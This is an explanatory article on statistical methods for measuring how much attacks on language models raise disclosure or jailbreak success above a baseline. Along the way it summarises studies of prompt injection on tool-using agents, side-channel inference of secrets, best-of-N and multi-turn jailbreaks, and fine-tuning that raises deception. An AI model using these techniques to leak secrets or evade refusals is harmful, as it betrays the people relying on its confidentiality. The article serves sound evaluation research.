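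The guessing rate has to be measured for the kind of secret being tested. The prior-only attacker was right about the cost of making one unit 16.0% of the time, counting any estimate within 10% as a success. One disguise that had kept margins close to their guessing rate let an attacker recover up to 38.2% of these costs, depending on its settings. The guessing rate also depends on how typical the secrets are, so a test filled with typical values will have a higher baseline than one filled with unusual values, even with the same system and attacker. The prior-only attacker was never right on the test cases from firms with unusual margins.

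When a test has a fixed set of answers, its guessing rate may be known exactly. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word and asked it to write a story. A second copy of the model saw two stories and had to pick the one written with that word, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

When the prompt stated the word with no instruction to keep it secret, the guesser was right in 97% to 100% of trials for four of the five main models and in 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Holtzman and West told the models not to mention the word or hint at it, the guesser's accuracy fell by 20 to 27 points for three models, to between 70.5% and 79.3%, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. It stayed at 78% for Opus. The word never appeared in any story, but the models gave it away through their choice of setting, topic and imagery.

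GPT-5.4's below-chance score is no safer than a score of 50%, because a guesser that is wrong more often than chance is still picking up something about the secret. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, GPT-5.4's score fell further, to 8.8%. Its stories had moved so far from the word that a guesser who reversed every choice would have been right 91.2% of the time. Subtracting the first score from the second would give a lift of −33 points, even though the change made the secret easier to identify, at least for someone who knows to reverse the choices.

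Small departures from 50% should be interpreted with some caution. The 420 trials per model compare stories for only 15 secret words, in every pairing and both orders, so they contain less information than 420 independent trials would.

Testers can find the guessing rate by giving the guesser material that can't contain the secret. Holtzman and West's short jokes came close to this by accident, because several models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. The guesser scored between 46% and 55% on them, about the score expected when there is nothing to find. The company with the support assistant could compare each reply with the confidential field from a different customer's record. Any matches would be coincidences, and their rate would show how many of the apparent disclosures could also be coincidences. A random four-digit code would produce almost no such matches, but a yes-or-no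 field could produce a great many.

### Part of the attack in the baseline arm

Control contamination lowers the measured lift by raising the baseline towards the attack rate. If the baseline arm reproduces half of the attack's effect, the measured lift is half the true lift.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* with what they call "cleaned weak controls". They tested a tool-using agent with access to private material. The material can reach an attacker through the arguments the agent passes to the tool, or through the tool's result when the system repeats it to the user. The attack prompts push the agent to reproduce the material exactly. The cleaned controls keep the structure of the task but leave out every explicit cue to extract anything.

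The same paper also compares its attack with cruder, "naive" prompts to find out whether a more careful attack works better. The table shows the share of prompts that leaked at least one private item. It covers the three models that have results for all three kinds of prompt.

| Model and route | Attack | Naive prompts | Cleaned control | Lift over naive | Lift over cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
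| MiniMax-M2.7, tool arguments | 26.7% | 18.0% | 1.3% | 8.7 points | 25.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, tool arguments | 30.7% | 20.0% | 0% | 10.7 points | 30.7 points |
| GPT-4o, tool arguments | 99.3% | 86.0% | 0% | 13.3 points | 99.3 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7, tool result | 37.3% | 8.0% | 0.7% | 29.3 points | 36.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, tool result | 40.0% | 5.3% | 0% | 34.7 points | 40.0 points |
| GPT-4o, tool result | 100% | 26.0% | 2.0% | 74.0 points | 98.0 points |

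For GPT-4o and tool arguments, the attack's lift is 13.3 points over the naive prompts and 99.3 points over the cleaned control. The first figure measures how much the careful attack adds to a crude one, while the second is the better estimate of what attacking adds to ordinary work. A reader who treated the naive prompts as an attack-free baseline would conclude that GPT-4o leaks this material 86% of the time unprovoked, but there were no leaks in the cleaned control. The gap suggests that the naive prompts still contain some kind of request for the private material.

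Cleaning can also remove too much. If a control loses both the cues and any reason for the agent to handle the private material, the two arms no longer contain the same task. Huang and colleagues kept the task structure for this reason, but their controls gave inconsistent results. In the main experiment, MiniMax-M2.7 leaked through the tool's result for 37.3% of attack prompts and 0.7% of cleaned ones. In a separate test of the attack's components, with the same model and route, the full attack leaked 3.3% of the time and the cleaned variant 12.0%. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that no single attack is best in every setting. It is also a reason to try more than one version of a control before relying on its leak rate.

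Researchers can look for contamination by removing the suspect parts of the baseline prompt one at a time and checking whether the leakage rate falls. They should also start each run in a fresh session, because an agent with a memory could carry instructions over from the attack arm. Any instruction to keep the secret has to be the same in both arms. Holtzman and West's results for GPT-5.4 changed by 57 points when they added such an instruction.

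### Leakage behind a baseline of zero

The opposite mistake is to record a baseline of zero when information is getting out by a route that the judge does not examine.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The researchers then asked each model for the number directly, using five questions and four different secrets. The models refused all 160 times. By the usual measure, baseline leakage was zero, so an attack could raise it by up to 100 percentage points.

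But the models' answers to other requests still depended on the secret. Fairoze and colleagues asked them for harmless things such as lists of random numbers, and trained a small language model to predict the secret from the answers. The small model recovered every two-digit secret in the test sample from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, where a random guess succeeds once in 10,000 times, it recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini. These results are for the requests and prediction method that worked best for each model. The 82% for Opus required adapting the requests to the digits already recovered. With fixed requests, the small model recovered 44% from Opus. For two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, it did no better than chance on secrets of four digits or more.

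The leakage probably occurs because a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, even in a list that is supposed to be random. An observer who sees enough lists can notice which number is missing. Fairoze and colleagues tested this by placing several numbers in the prompt and telling the model to protect only one. Only the protected number could be recovered at a rate far above chance. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, although this mostly reflects a gap between the models that leaked and those that barely did.

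Stronger secrecy instructions can therefore make this kind of leakage worse. With a one-line instruction, 5.4% of the predicted digits for Opus were correct, no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With a long and emphatic confidentiality policy, 64.3% were correct. If a company lengthened its instructions until direct questions stopped working, its measured baseline might fall while the secret became easier to infer.

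This route is narrower than direct disclosure because the observer has to know the secret's length and which model is in use, and has to query that model many times in advance. Open-ended text revealed almost nothing about the numbers, whereas the stories in Holtzman and West's study did reveal words. Personal facts fell somewhere in between. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from Opus's answers to routine tasks whether its context contained a given fact about a user, such as a health condition. The classifier's true-positive rate was 31.9 percentage points higher than its false-positive rate, compared with a difference of 5.8 points for a judge that only looked for mentions of the fact. The experiment covered a single user profile.

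For an observer who can meet those conditions, the headroom is much smaller than it appears from the refusals. An attack that made Opus state a four-digit secret every time would have a lift of 100 points over direct questions, but only 18 points over what the observer could already infer from lists of numbers.

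## Which measure of lift to report

Subtracting the baseline rate from the attack rate is only one way to compare them. Three other measures are in common use, and they can disagree about where an attack had more effect. With p₁ for the attack rate and p₀ for the baseline rate, the four are:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

headroom-normalised lift = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀)

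| Measure | Middling assistant (30% to 60%) | Leaky assistant (90% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 30 points | 5 points |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.06 |
| Odds ratio | 3.5 | 2.11 |
| Headroom-normalised lift | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The difference, the ratio and the odds ratio all make the attack look stronger on the middling assistant, but headroom-normalised lift makes it look stronger on the leaky one.

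### What each measure answers

The difference is the number of extra disclosures per 100 runs, which is 30 for the middling assistant and 5 for the leaky one. A company that wants to know how much additional harm an attacker could do needs this number.

The ratio is how many times as often the assistant discloses under attack as without one. We can also use it to estimate how often the attack caused the disclosure. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that, under certain assumptions, 1 − 1 ÷ ratio is the share of disclosures under attack that would not have happened without it. That share is 50% for the middling assistant and about 5% for the leaky one, so if the leaky assistant gives away a secret during an attack, the attack is probably not the reason. Courts have often used a ratio above 2 as a test of legal responsibility, because the exposure is then more likely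 than not to have caused the harm.

Headroom-normalised lift measures the proportional fall in the number of runs in which the assistant keeps the field confidential. The middling assistant kept it confidential in 140 baseline runs and 80 attack runs, a fall of 43%. The leaky one kept it confidential in 20 baseline runs and 10 attack runs, a fall of 50%. The ranking reverses because the ratio compares disclosures, while headroom-normalised lift compares non-disclosures. When an assistant already discloses the field in most baseline runs, a few more disclosures barely raise the ratio but can remove a large share of the remaining non-disclosures.

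The odds ratio combines the two comparisons by dividing the relative change in disclosures by the relative change in non-disclosures. On the middling assistant, disclosures doubled and non-disclosures fell to 0.571 times their former number, so the odds ratio is 2.0 ÷ 0.571 = 3.5. Counting non-disclosures instead would give 1 ÷ 3.5, so the strength of the effect doesn't depend on which outcome the researchers count. This makes the odds ratio convenient for statistical models. However, an odds ratio of 3.5 is easy to misread as meaning that disclosure became 3.5 times as common, when it only doubled.

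Headroom-normalised lift has the practical advantage that harmless requests the model always answers do not change it. In the earlier example, such requests cut the difference from 45 points to 27, but headroom-normalised lift stays at 0.47 (45 ÷ 95 or 27 ÷ 57). A judge's false positives also leave it unchanged if the judge catches every real success and makes false positives at the same rate in both arms. By contrast, requests that the model never answers reduce headroom-normalised lift but leave the ratio unchanged.

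### Where headroom normalisation comes from

The formula comes from pest control. Some insects in any test die without being poisoned, so the death rate among treated insects overstates the poison's effect. The usual correction, from Abbott's *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide* (1925), subtracts the untreated group's death rate from the treated group's and divides the result by the share of the untreated group that survived. If 20% of untreated insects die and 60% of treated ones do, the insecticide is estimated to have killed 40 ÷ 80, or half, of the insects that would otherwise have lived. IRAC's *Test methods introduction and overview*, a guide to testing insects for insecticide resistance, tells laboratories to correct their results this way.

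Other fields use the same expression. Tian and Pearl note that epidemiologists call it the "relative difference" and use it to measure how susceptible a population is to a risk factor. In Cheng's 1997 psychological theory of how people judge the strength of causes, it is "causal power", the effect a cause would have if all other causes of the outcome were absent.

Applied to an attack, this means that a secret has to survive two separate threats, ordinary leakage and the attack:

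1 − attack rate = (1 − baseline rate) × (1 − causal power)

For the leaky assistant, the formula gives 0.05 = 0.10 × 0.50. It predicts that the attack would still succeed half the time if the company removed every ordinary cause of leakage. This assumes that the attack works independently of the ordinary leaks. An attack that works by exaggerating the assistant's existing tendency to leak might achieve very little once the company had fixed that tendency.

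### When the figure is a probability

Pearl's "probability of sufficiency" is, in this setting, the chance that the attack turns a non-disclosing case into a disclosing one. In medicine, it is the probability that a healthy person who was not exposed to something would have become ill if exposed. The 0.50 does not necessarily equal this probability, though it is easily read that way.

Tian and Pearl prove that headroom-normalised lift equals the probability of sufficiency under two assumptions. The first is that the attacked cases differ from the others only in the attack, which a well-run experiment can arrange by testing the same scenarios in both arms. The second is monotonicity, or "no prevention", which means that the attack never stops a disclosure that would otherwise have happened. Under these assumptions, the lift is the proportion of all scenarios in which the attack caused a disclosure.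 Dividing it by the headroom gives the proportion among scenarios that had no disclosure at baseline.

The second assumption is often doubtful. The advertising study by Davidson and colleagues found interventions that pushed some targets out of the top two, and any attack that makes a model suspicious could have a similar effect. Without the assumption, headroom-normalised lift is only the lowest value that the probability of sufficiency can take:

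(p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀) ≤ probability of sufficiency ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀)

The lower limit is zero if the lift is negative. The probability is between 0.43 and 0.86 for the middling assistant and between 0.50 and 1 for the leaky one. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the two rates alone which assistant's safe scenarios the attack is more likely to convert.

The leaky assistant's paired results could narrow this down. If the assistant began to disclose in 10 scenarios under attack and stopped in none, the attack converted 10 of the 20 safe scenarios, and 0.50 is right. If it began to disclose in 20 and stopped in 10, the attack converted all 20 safe scenarios, but headroom-normalised lift would still be 0.50. Headroom-normalised lift can be zero when the probability of sufficiency is 1, if the attack converts every safe scenario and makes an equal number of leaking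 ones safe.

Unlike a probability, the figure can also be negative. In the MLCommons benchmark, unsafe responses about sexual content became slightly rarer under attack, which gives a figure of about −0.03. A negative value means that the attack prevented some failures or that the rates differed by chance.

Run-to-run variation can also break the no-prevention assumption, because an assistant may by chance disclose the secret in a baseline run and keep it in the paired attack run. Watson and Beckers show that when the outcome is purely random and no hidden factor makes some cases more prone to it than others, the probability of sufficiency equals the attack rate. The earlier assistant, whose every run had a 90% chance of disclosure without the attack and a 95% chance with it, therefore has a probability of sufficiency of 95%, since keeping the secret in one baseline run has no bearing on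 the next run. Its headroom-normalised lift is only 0.50. For a middling assistant of this kind, the two numbers would be 60% and 0.43.

Headroom-normalised lift still correctly describes such an assistant, since the attack halves its chance of keeping the secret, but the lift is not the chance of converting a case.

### Instability near the ceiling

When the baseline is high, headroom-normalised lift magnifies any error in the measured lift because it divides by a small number. Each percentage point of lift adds 0.10 to the normalised value at a 90% baseline and 1.0 at a 99% baseline.

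Suppose an assistant disclosed in 199 of 200 baseline runs. If it discloses in all 200 attack runs, headroom-normalised lift is 1, the highest possible value. Lift is 0 if it discloses in 199 and −1 if it discloses in 198. A difference of two runs therefore changes the result from complete success to an apparent reversal.

The measured baseline has random error, and it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of headroom-normalised lift. If an attack raises the true disclosure rate from 99% to 99.5%, the true headroom-normalised lift is 0.50. But with 200 runs per arm, about one experiment in ten would give a negative figure. In about one in seven, every baseline run would disclose, so the measured headroom would be zero and the headroom-normalised lift would be undefined.

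The ratio and the odds ratio have a similar problem at the other end of the scale. The refusing assistant never disclosed at baseline, so calculating either one requires dividing by zero. Its headroom-normalised lift is 0.01, the same as the difference.

Negative results can also be much larger in magnitude than positive ones. Headroom-normalised lift can't exceed 1, but with a baseline of 90% it can fall to −9 if an attack stops all disclosure. One such result could cancel out nine perfect attacks in an average.

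### Deception in a fine-tuning benchmark

Two recent benchmarks use headroom normalisation. Both compare two rates that start from different baselines, so the same choice of measure arises, although neither tests an attack.

The first concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated requests. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after. They divide each increase by the headroom because some kinds of misbehaviour start out much more common than others. They also publish the base rates and raw differences, so readers can check how the division changes the results.

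| Model and behaviour | Rate before fine-tuning | Average raw difference | Headroom-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, hallucination | 18.1% | 33.4 points | 0.406 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, deception | 46.0% | 23.7 points | 0.446 |
| Gemma-4-31B, deception | 70.3% | 12.3 points | 0.425 |

On Llama, hallucination rose by more percentage points than deception, but by a smaller share of the headroom. Deception on Gemma rose by little more than a third as many percentage points as hallucination on Llama, but by a larger share of the headroom.

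The choice of measure affects one of the study's main impressions, that deception is especially easy to induce. Excluding Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly changed, deception has the largest normalised increase on six of the seven remaining models but the largest raw increase on only three. On Llama, it ranks first by normalised increase and sixth by raw increase. Domingues and colleagues caution that deception started from a high rate and that readers should interpret its normalised values with the limited headroom in mind.

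Instability is not a serious problem in this benchmark. The smallest headroom is 0.297, for deception on Gemma-4-31B, so dividing by headroom multiplies a raw difference by at most about 3.4. The choice of measure also made almost no difference to a separate analysis of whether the eight behaviours rise and fall together.

The normalised values are harder to defend as probabilities of conversion, and the study doesn't present them that way. Its control models, fine-tuned on harmless answers instead of harmful ones, became less deceptive on average, with a normalised change of −0.114. Fine-tuning can therefore prevent deception as well as cause it, and the harmful datasets may have done some of both.

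### A comparison that changes sign

In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) study unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Their models sort customers' banking questions into categories. In one experiment, they made one model unlearn four categories and trained another without examples of those categories. They then trained both models on a few of the deleted examples for 25 updates and tracked the average probability that each model gave to the right category on new questions.

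A model's gain is its average probability over those updates minus its probability at the start. If the unlearned model gains more than the retrained one, the unlearning may have left something behind that makes the deleted material easier to recover. For Qwen3.5-9B, with one deleted example per category, one run gave these results:

| Version | Starting probability | Headroom | Gain | Gain ÷ headroom |
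|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 0.614 | 0.386 | 0.260 | 0.67 |
| Retrained | 0.477 | 0.523 | 0.281 | 0.54 |

The unlearned model gained 0.021 less than the retrained one, but its normalised gain, the share of its headroom that it gained, was larger. Both differences kept the same sign in all six combinations of the number of examples and random seed, ranging from −0.070 to −0.016 for gain and from 0.043 to 0.151 for normalised gain. Some of the individual intervals include zero, and the six results are not independent because they all start from the same pair of trained models. Still, a researcher who reported only one measure could have concluded that the unlearned model recovered faster or more slowly, depending on the measure.

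Wu and Lim report both measures and treat the headroom version as a secondary check. They point out that neither adjustment measures how fast a model intrinsically learns. The unlearned version of another model, Apertus-8B, gained more by both measures in every combination, so the conclusion for that model does not depend on which measure is used.

When both gains are positive, the two measures can rank two systems differently only if the system that starts higher has the smaller raw gain. If it has the larger raw gain, dividing by its smaller headroom widens its lead. Researchers can therefore tell from the raw rates whether normalisation could reverse a comparison.

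### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

A study with several groups of requests can normalise each group and average the results, or it can average the lifts and the headrooms first and then divide. These give different answers. Suppose that an attack changes disclosure as follows in two groups of 100 scenarios:

| Group | Baseline rate | Attack rate | Lift | Headroom | Headroom-normalised lift |
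|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 50 points | 0.20 |
| Deliveries | 98% | 97% | −1 point | 2 points | −0.50 |

The attack caused ten more disclosures about billing and only one fewer about deliveries, yet the average of the two normalised values is −0.15, which suggests that the attack reduces disclosure. The ratio of averages is 0.17, because the average lift is 4.5 points and the average headroom is 26 points.

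The ratio of averages weights each group by its headroom, so billing counts 25 times as much as deliveries. It describes the pooled set of scenarios that were safe at baseline. The average of ratios weights both groups equally and describes the typical group, but a group with hardly any headroom can dominate the result.

Wu and Lim use the ratio of averages because averaging the ratios for individual questions can give a lot of weight to questions whose probability starts near one. For yes-or-no outcomes with one run per scenario, a scenario's ratio is undefined whenever the baseline run disclosed, because the headroom is zero.

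Domingues and colleagues average the ratios so that each kind of misbehaviour counts equally towards a model's score. This is reasonable when no headroom is below 0.297, but it would be a poor choice for a set of attacks that included targets like the leakiest models in SwarmLeak, which disclosed in nearly every run.

### What to publish

A study should first report the two raw rates and the number of runs behind them, because readers can calculate all four measures from these. It should then give the difference with a confidence interval, and can add a normalised figure if that has its own interval.

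Headroom-normalised lift needs its own confidence interval. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, found that researchers commonly corrected a death rate with Abbott's formula but kept the measure of uncertainty from the uncorrected rate, which is invalid and makes the result look more reliable than it is. The leaky assistant's attack rate of 95% has a margin of error of about 3 points. Applying that margin to its headroom-normalised lift would give a range of 0.47 to 0.53. The correct interval, which accounts for the error in both arms and for the division, runs from −0.04 to 0.76.

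For the two assistants, the company could publish the following, with 95% intervals that treat the arms as separate samples:

| | Middling | Leaky |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline arm | 60 of 200 (30%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Attack arm | 120 of 200 (60%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Difference | 30 points (20.7 to 39.3) | 5 points (−0.1 to 10.1) |
| Headroom-normalised lift | 0.43 (0.31 to 0.53) | 0.50 (−0.04 to 0.76) |

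The intervals for the difference are far apart, so the attack almost certainly adds more disclosures on the middling assistant than on the leaky one. The intervals for headroom-normalised lift overlap almost entirely, so there is no good evidence that the attack uses up a larger share of the leaky assistant's headroom, and the reversal in the ranking could easily be due to chance.

The company should also choose its main measure before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever one favours the conclusion it wants. If the model discloses in every baseline run, the company should publish the two rates and leave out the normalised figure.

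## How repeated attempts create and erase lift

The company ran each scenario once in each arm, which gives a one-attempt rate, the chance that a single response succeeds. Many studies instead give an attack K attempts at each request and report a K-attempt rate, the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. The lift can grow or vanish as K increases, even if the attack works equally well on every attempt.

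### The arithmetic of trying again

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose that, for every request, an attempt succeeds 2% of the time without an attack and 6% of the time with it.

| Attempts per request | Without the attack | With the attack | Lift |
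|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.0 points |
| 25 | 39.7% | 78.7% | 39.1 points |
| 100 | 86.7% | 99.8% | 13.1 points |
| 200 | 98.2% | 100.0% | 1.8 points |

The lift peaks at about 27 attempts and then shrinks as both arms approach 100%. At 200 attempts it has almost disappeared, even though the attack triples the success rate of each attempt.

The other measures of lift also change with K. The ratio falls from 3.0 at one attempt to 1.02 at 200, while headroom-normalised lift rises from 0.04 to almost 1. At 200 attempts, the attack therefore looks nearly useless by the ratio and nearly perfect by headroom-normalised lift. In this example, one attempt with the attack is equivalent to about three without it at any K, because 0.98 to the power 3.06 is 0.94. So 25 attempts with the attack are as likely to succeed as about 77 without it.

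Real attempts are often not independent. At a temperature of zero, a model gives mostly the same response each time, so asking again gains little. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* when they sent unchanged requests 500 times. Some attacks also revise each attempt based on the last refusal, and the formula does not describe those attacks.

### Requests of different difficulty

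The formula applies to one request at a time. The rate for a set of requests is the average of the formula's results for each request, which is not the same as putting the average p into the formula.

Suppose that without an attack, the model complies with a tenth of the requests on 20% of attempts and never complies with the others. The one-attempt rate is still 2%, but 25 attempts give a rate of 10% rather than 40%, and further attempts add almost nothing. For a given one-attempt rate, variation between requests always lowers the rate for several attempts.

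It also means that attacks with the same one-attempt lift can have very different lifts at 25 attempts:

| Effect of the attack | Lift at 1 attempt | Lift at 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Raises compliance from 20% to 60% on the same tenth of requests | 4 points | 0 points |
| Extends the 20% rate to three tenths of requests | 4 points | 20 points |
| Gives every request a 6% chance | 4 points | 69 points |

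Repeated attempts can thus reveal whether an attack makes new requests vulnerable or only makes the vulnerable ones fail sooner.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed the sampling settings of Llama 2 13B Chat on 100 harmful requests. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests were less likely to succeed on any single attempt, but fewer had practically no chance of succeeding.

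Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared random alterations of a request with text written by a specially trained model. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the trained model did better on a single attempt, but random alteration had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, random alteration succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained model on 75.2%.

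Feng and colleagues assume that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large K, this gives:

share of requests with no success ≈ C × K^(−α)

C and α are constants estimated from the data, and α is small when many requests have success rates near zero. If α is 0.4 and 25 attempts all fail on 60% of requests, 250 attempts will all fail on about 24%. If every request instead had the same 2% chance of success per attempt, 25 attempts would also all fail on 60% of requests, but 250 would all fail on only 0.6%.

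In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes this formula. In tests of five open models with up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, the exponent α drifted as the number of attempts grew. Biroli's own model has fewer requests with extremely low success rates, so the remaining resistance eventually disappears faster than it would with a fixed α. The disagreement matters most when researchers extrapolate far beyond the number of attempts they made. In both accounts, the curve depends on how success rates vary between requests, so a one-attempt lift isn't enough to predict the lift at 25 attempts.

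### Lift from unequal attempts

An attack that does nothing can appear to have a large lift if it gets more attempts than the baseline. If each response had a 2% chance of success in both arms, 25 attempts in the attack arm and one in the baseline arm would give success rates of about 40% and 2%.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method left the request unchanged and drew 8 responses under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the best response, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. The second method spent 500 steps refining an addition to the request but drew only one response to the final version. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of success per response succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Comparing the two rates therefore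 doesn't establish which method is more effective. They suggest that a fairer test would have sampled responses to 392 of the 500 intermediate versions.

Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, who gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but gave the unchanged requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of requests and the baseline was 31%, an apparent lift of 57 points. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unchanged request at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once, while many of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%.

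The remaining 5 points are a poor estimate of the best jailbreak's lift because the 83% and the 88% come from different judges. The experiment also used an unusually high temperature of 2.0, and some of the requests were harmless. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but the same mistake is possible with any model.

### The same request asked 100 times

In their October 2026 study of eight attacks, Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment at an ordinary temperature. With a single response per request, none of their 50 unchanged requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B according to any of the three judges. They then drew 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

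The search for refusal phrases now counted all 50 requests as successes. The classifier trained on human preferences put the success rate at 80%, and the stricter judge, which rates how specific and convincing a response is, put it at 50%. A manual review without formal criteria put it at about 42%. Some responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The classifier comes from the same earlier work as the judge that produced Chouldechova and colleagues' 83%, so that figure may also be too high.

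The best of the eight attacks on Llama 2 scored 30% under the stricter judge, so using even the 50% from repeated requests as a baseline would give every attack a negative lift. That would be as misleading as comparing 50 attempts with one, because the attacks had between one and 25 responses per request and the repeated requests had 100.

The study used only 50 requests, so a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, however many responses each request gets. Its three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two of them date from 2023, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. It does show that a model with a baseline of 0% at one response per request can have a much higher baseline at many.

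### How false positives accumulate

Each additional response a judge scores is another chance for it to make a mistake. If a judge has a false-positive rate of f and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K responses is 1 − (1 − f)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% error rate and 50 responses produce a false success for 39.5% of requests. With 100 responses, the figure would be 63%, even if the model never complied. In practice, a judge may treat similar responses to the same request alike, so false successes would accumulate more slowly.

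These errors can hide a real lift. If the judge catches every real success and has the same false-positive rate in both arms, then:

observed lift = (1 − f)^K × true lift

A false-positive rate of 1% removes 1% of the lift at one attempt but 63% at 100 attempts. In the earlier example, the true lift of 13.1 points at 100 attempts would appear as 4.8 points.

Repeated attempts can also create a lift. Suppose the model never complies in either arm, but the judge wrongly marks as compliant 0.1% of plain refusals and 1% of the longer responses that the attack produces. The false lift is 0.9 percentage points with one attempt and 54 points with 100.

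When an attack makes repeated attempts, its measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. One of these, FITD, succeeded on 71.1% of requests to GPT-5 according to its own judge, but on only 12.0% when two other judges had to agree. The judges define success differently, which explains some of the gap. But an attack that continues until its judge reports a success will also tend to stop when that judge reports one by mistake.

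Hughes and colleagues dealt with this problem by reviewing every flagged response by hand. However, each run had already stopped at its first apparent success, so when they overturned a success, that request got no further attempts. This made some of their curves level off too early. Researchers can avoid this by drawing all K responses even if the judge flags an earlier one as a success.

### Equal attempts in both arms

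Testers can correct for unequal attempts by giving the unchanged requests as many attempts as the attack, with the same sampling settings, judge and method of choosing among responses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this matched baseline alongside a one-attempt baseline. The difference between the two baselines is the gain from retrying, and the difference between the matched baseline and the attack's result is the gain from changing the request.

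Hughes and colleagues ran such a comparison for an attack that randomly alters the text of a request. With 500 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 3.5 times the rate for unaltered requests with the same number of attempts. This implies a matched baseline of about 7% and a lift of about 17 points. Unaltered requests tried only once had a 0% success rate, and using that as the baseline would have made the lift 24 points. On the three models they highlight, the attack's success rate was 3.5 to 22 times the matched baseline, so retrying accounted for some but not most of the apparent lift.

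Comparisons between attacks also need equal numbers of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks the same limit on responses from the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, an attack that uses a second model to search for a wording that works, had a success rate of 60.5% at five responses, compared with 43.5% for random alteration. At 100 responses, random alteration led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

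Several attacks had final success rates close to the ceiling. Random alteration and Rainbow Teaming both reached 96.0%, using an average of 27.4 and 17.9 responses per request, respectively. ReNeLLM reached 99.0% with an average of 2.5. The number of attempts needed can therefore still distinguish attacks with similar final success rates.

The main results from He and colleagues do not include unchanged requests, so they do not show lift over an attack-free baseline. But Chouldechova and colleagues suggest random alteration as a tougher baseline than resampling, and *Fair ASR* reports results for it on three later models. Within 20 responses, random alteration succeeded on 7% of requests for GPT-5, 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A new attack that He and colleagues built reached 85%, 80% and 46% under the same limit, so retrying alone cannot explain the gaps of 34 to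 78 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues tested five conversational attacks under their original limits, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, and then under a common limit of 10 exchanges with no restarts. The results for GPT-5, scored by each attack's own judge, were:

| Attack | Original limits | Common limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | −35.2 points |
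| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | −5.7 points |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | −24.8 points |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | −20.1 points |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | +0.8 points |

ActorBreaker led Crescendo by 11 points under the original limits but trailed it by 10 under the common one. XTeaming's lead over Crescendo shrank from 32 points to 7. Much of their apparent advantage came from having more tries. In another test, Zhang and colleagues compared Crescendo's message writing, which follows one fixed strategy, with XTeaming's, which draws on a prepared set of strategies. Crescendo's reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while XTeaming's improved more slowly and ended up at a similar level.

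Researchers have to decide what counts as one attempt. A ten-turn conversation gives the target model ten chances to fail, so ten responses to the unchanged request are a better comparison than one. Attacks that use the same number of responses from the target model can still differ in effort. ReNeLLM needs few of these responses partly because it may use another model to rewrite a request many times before sending it, and He and colleagues count those calls separately.

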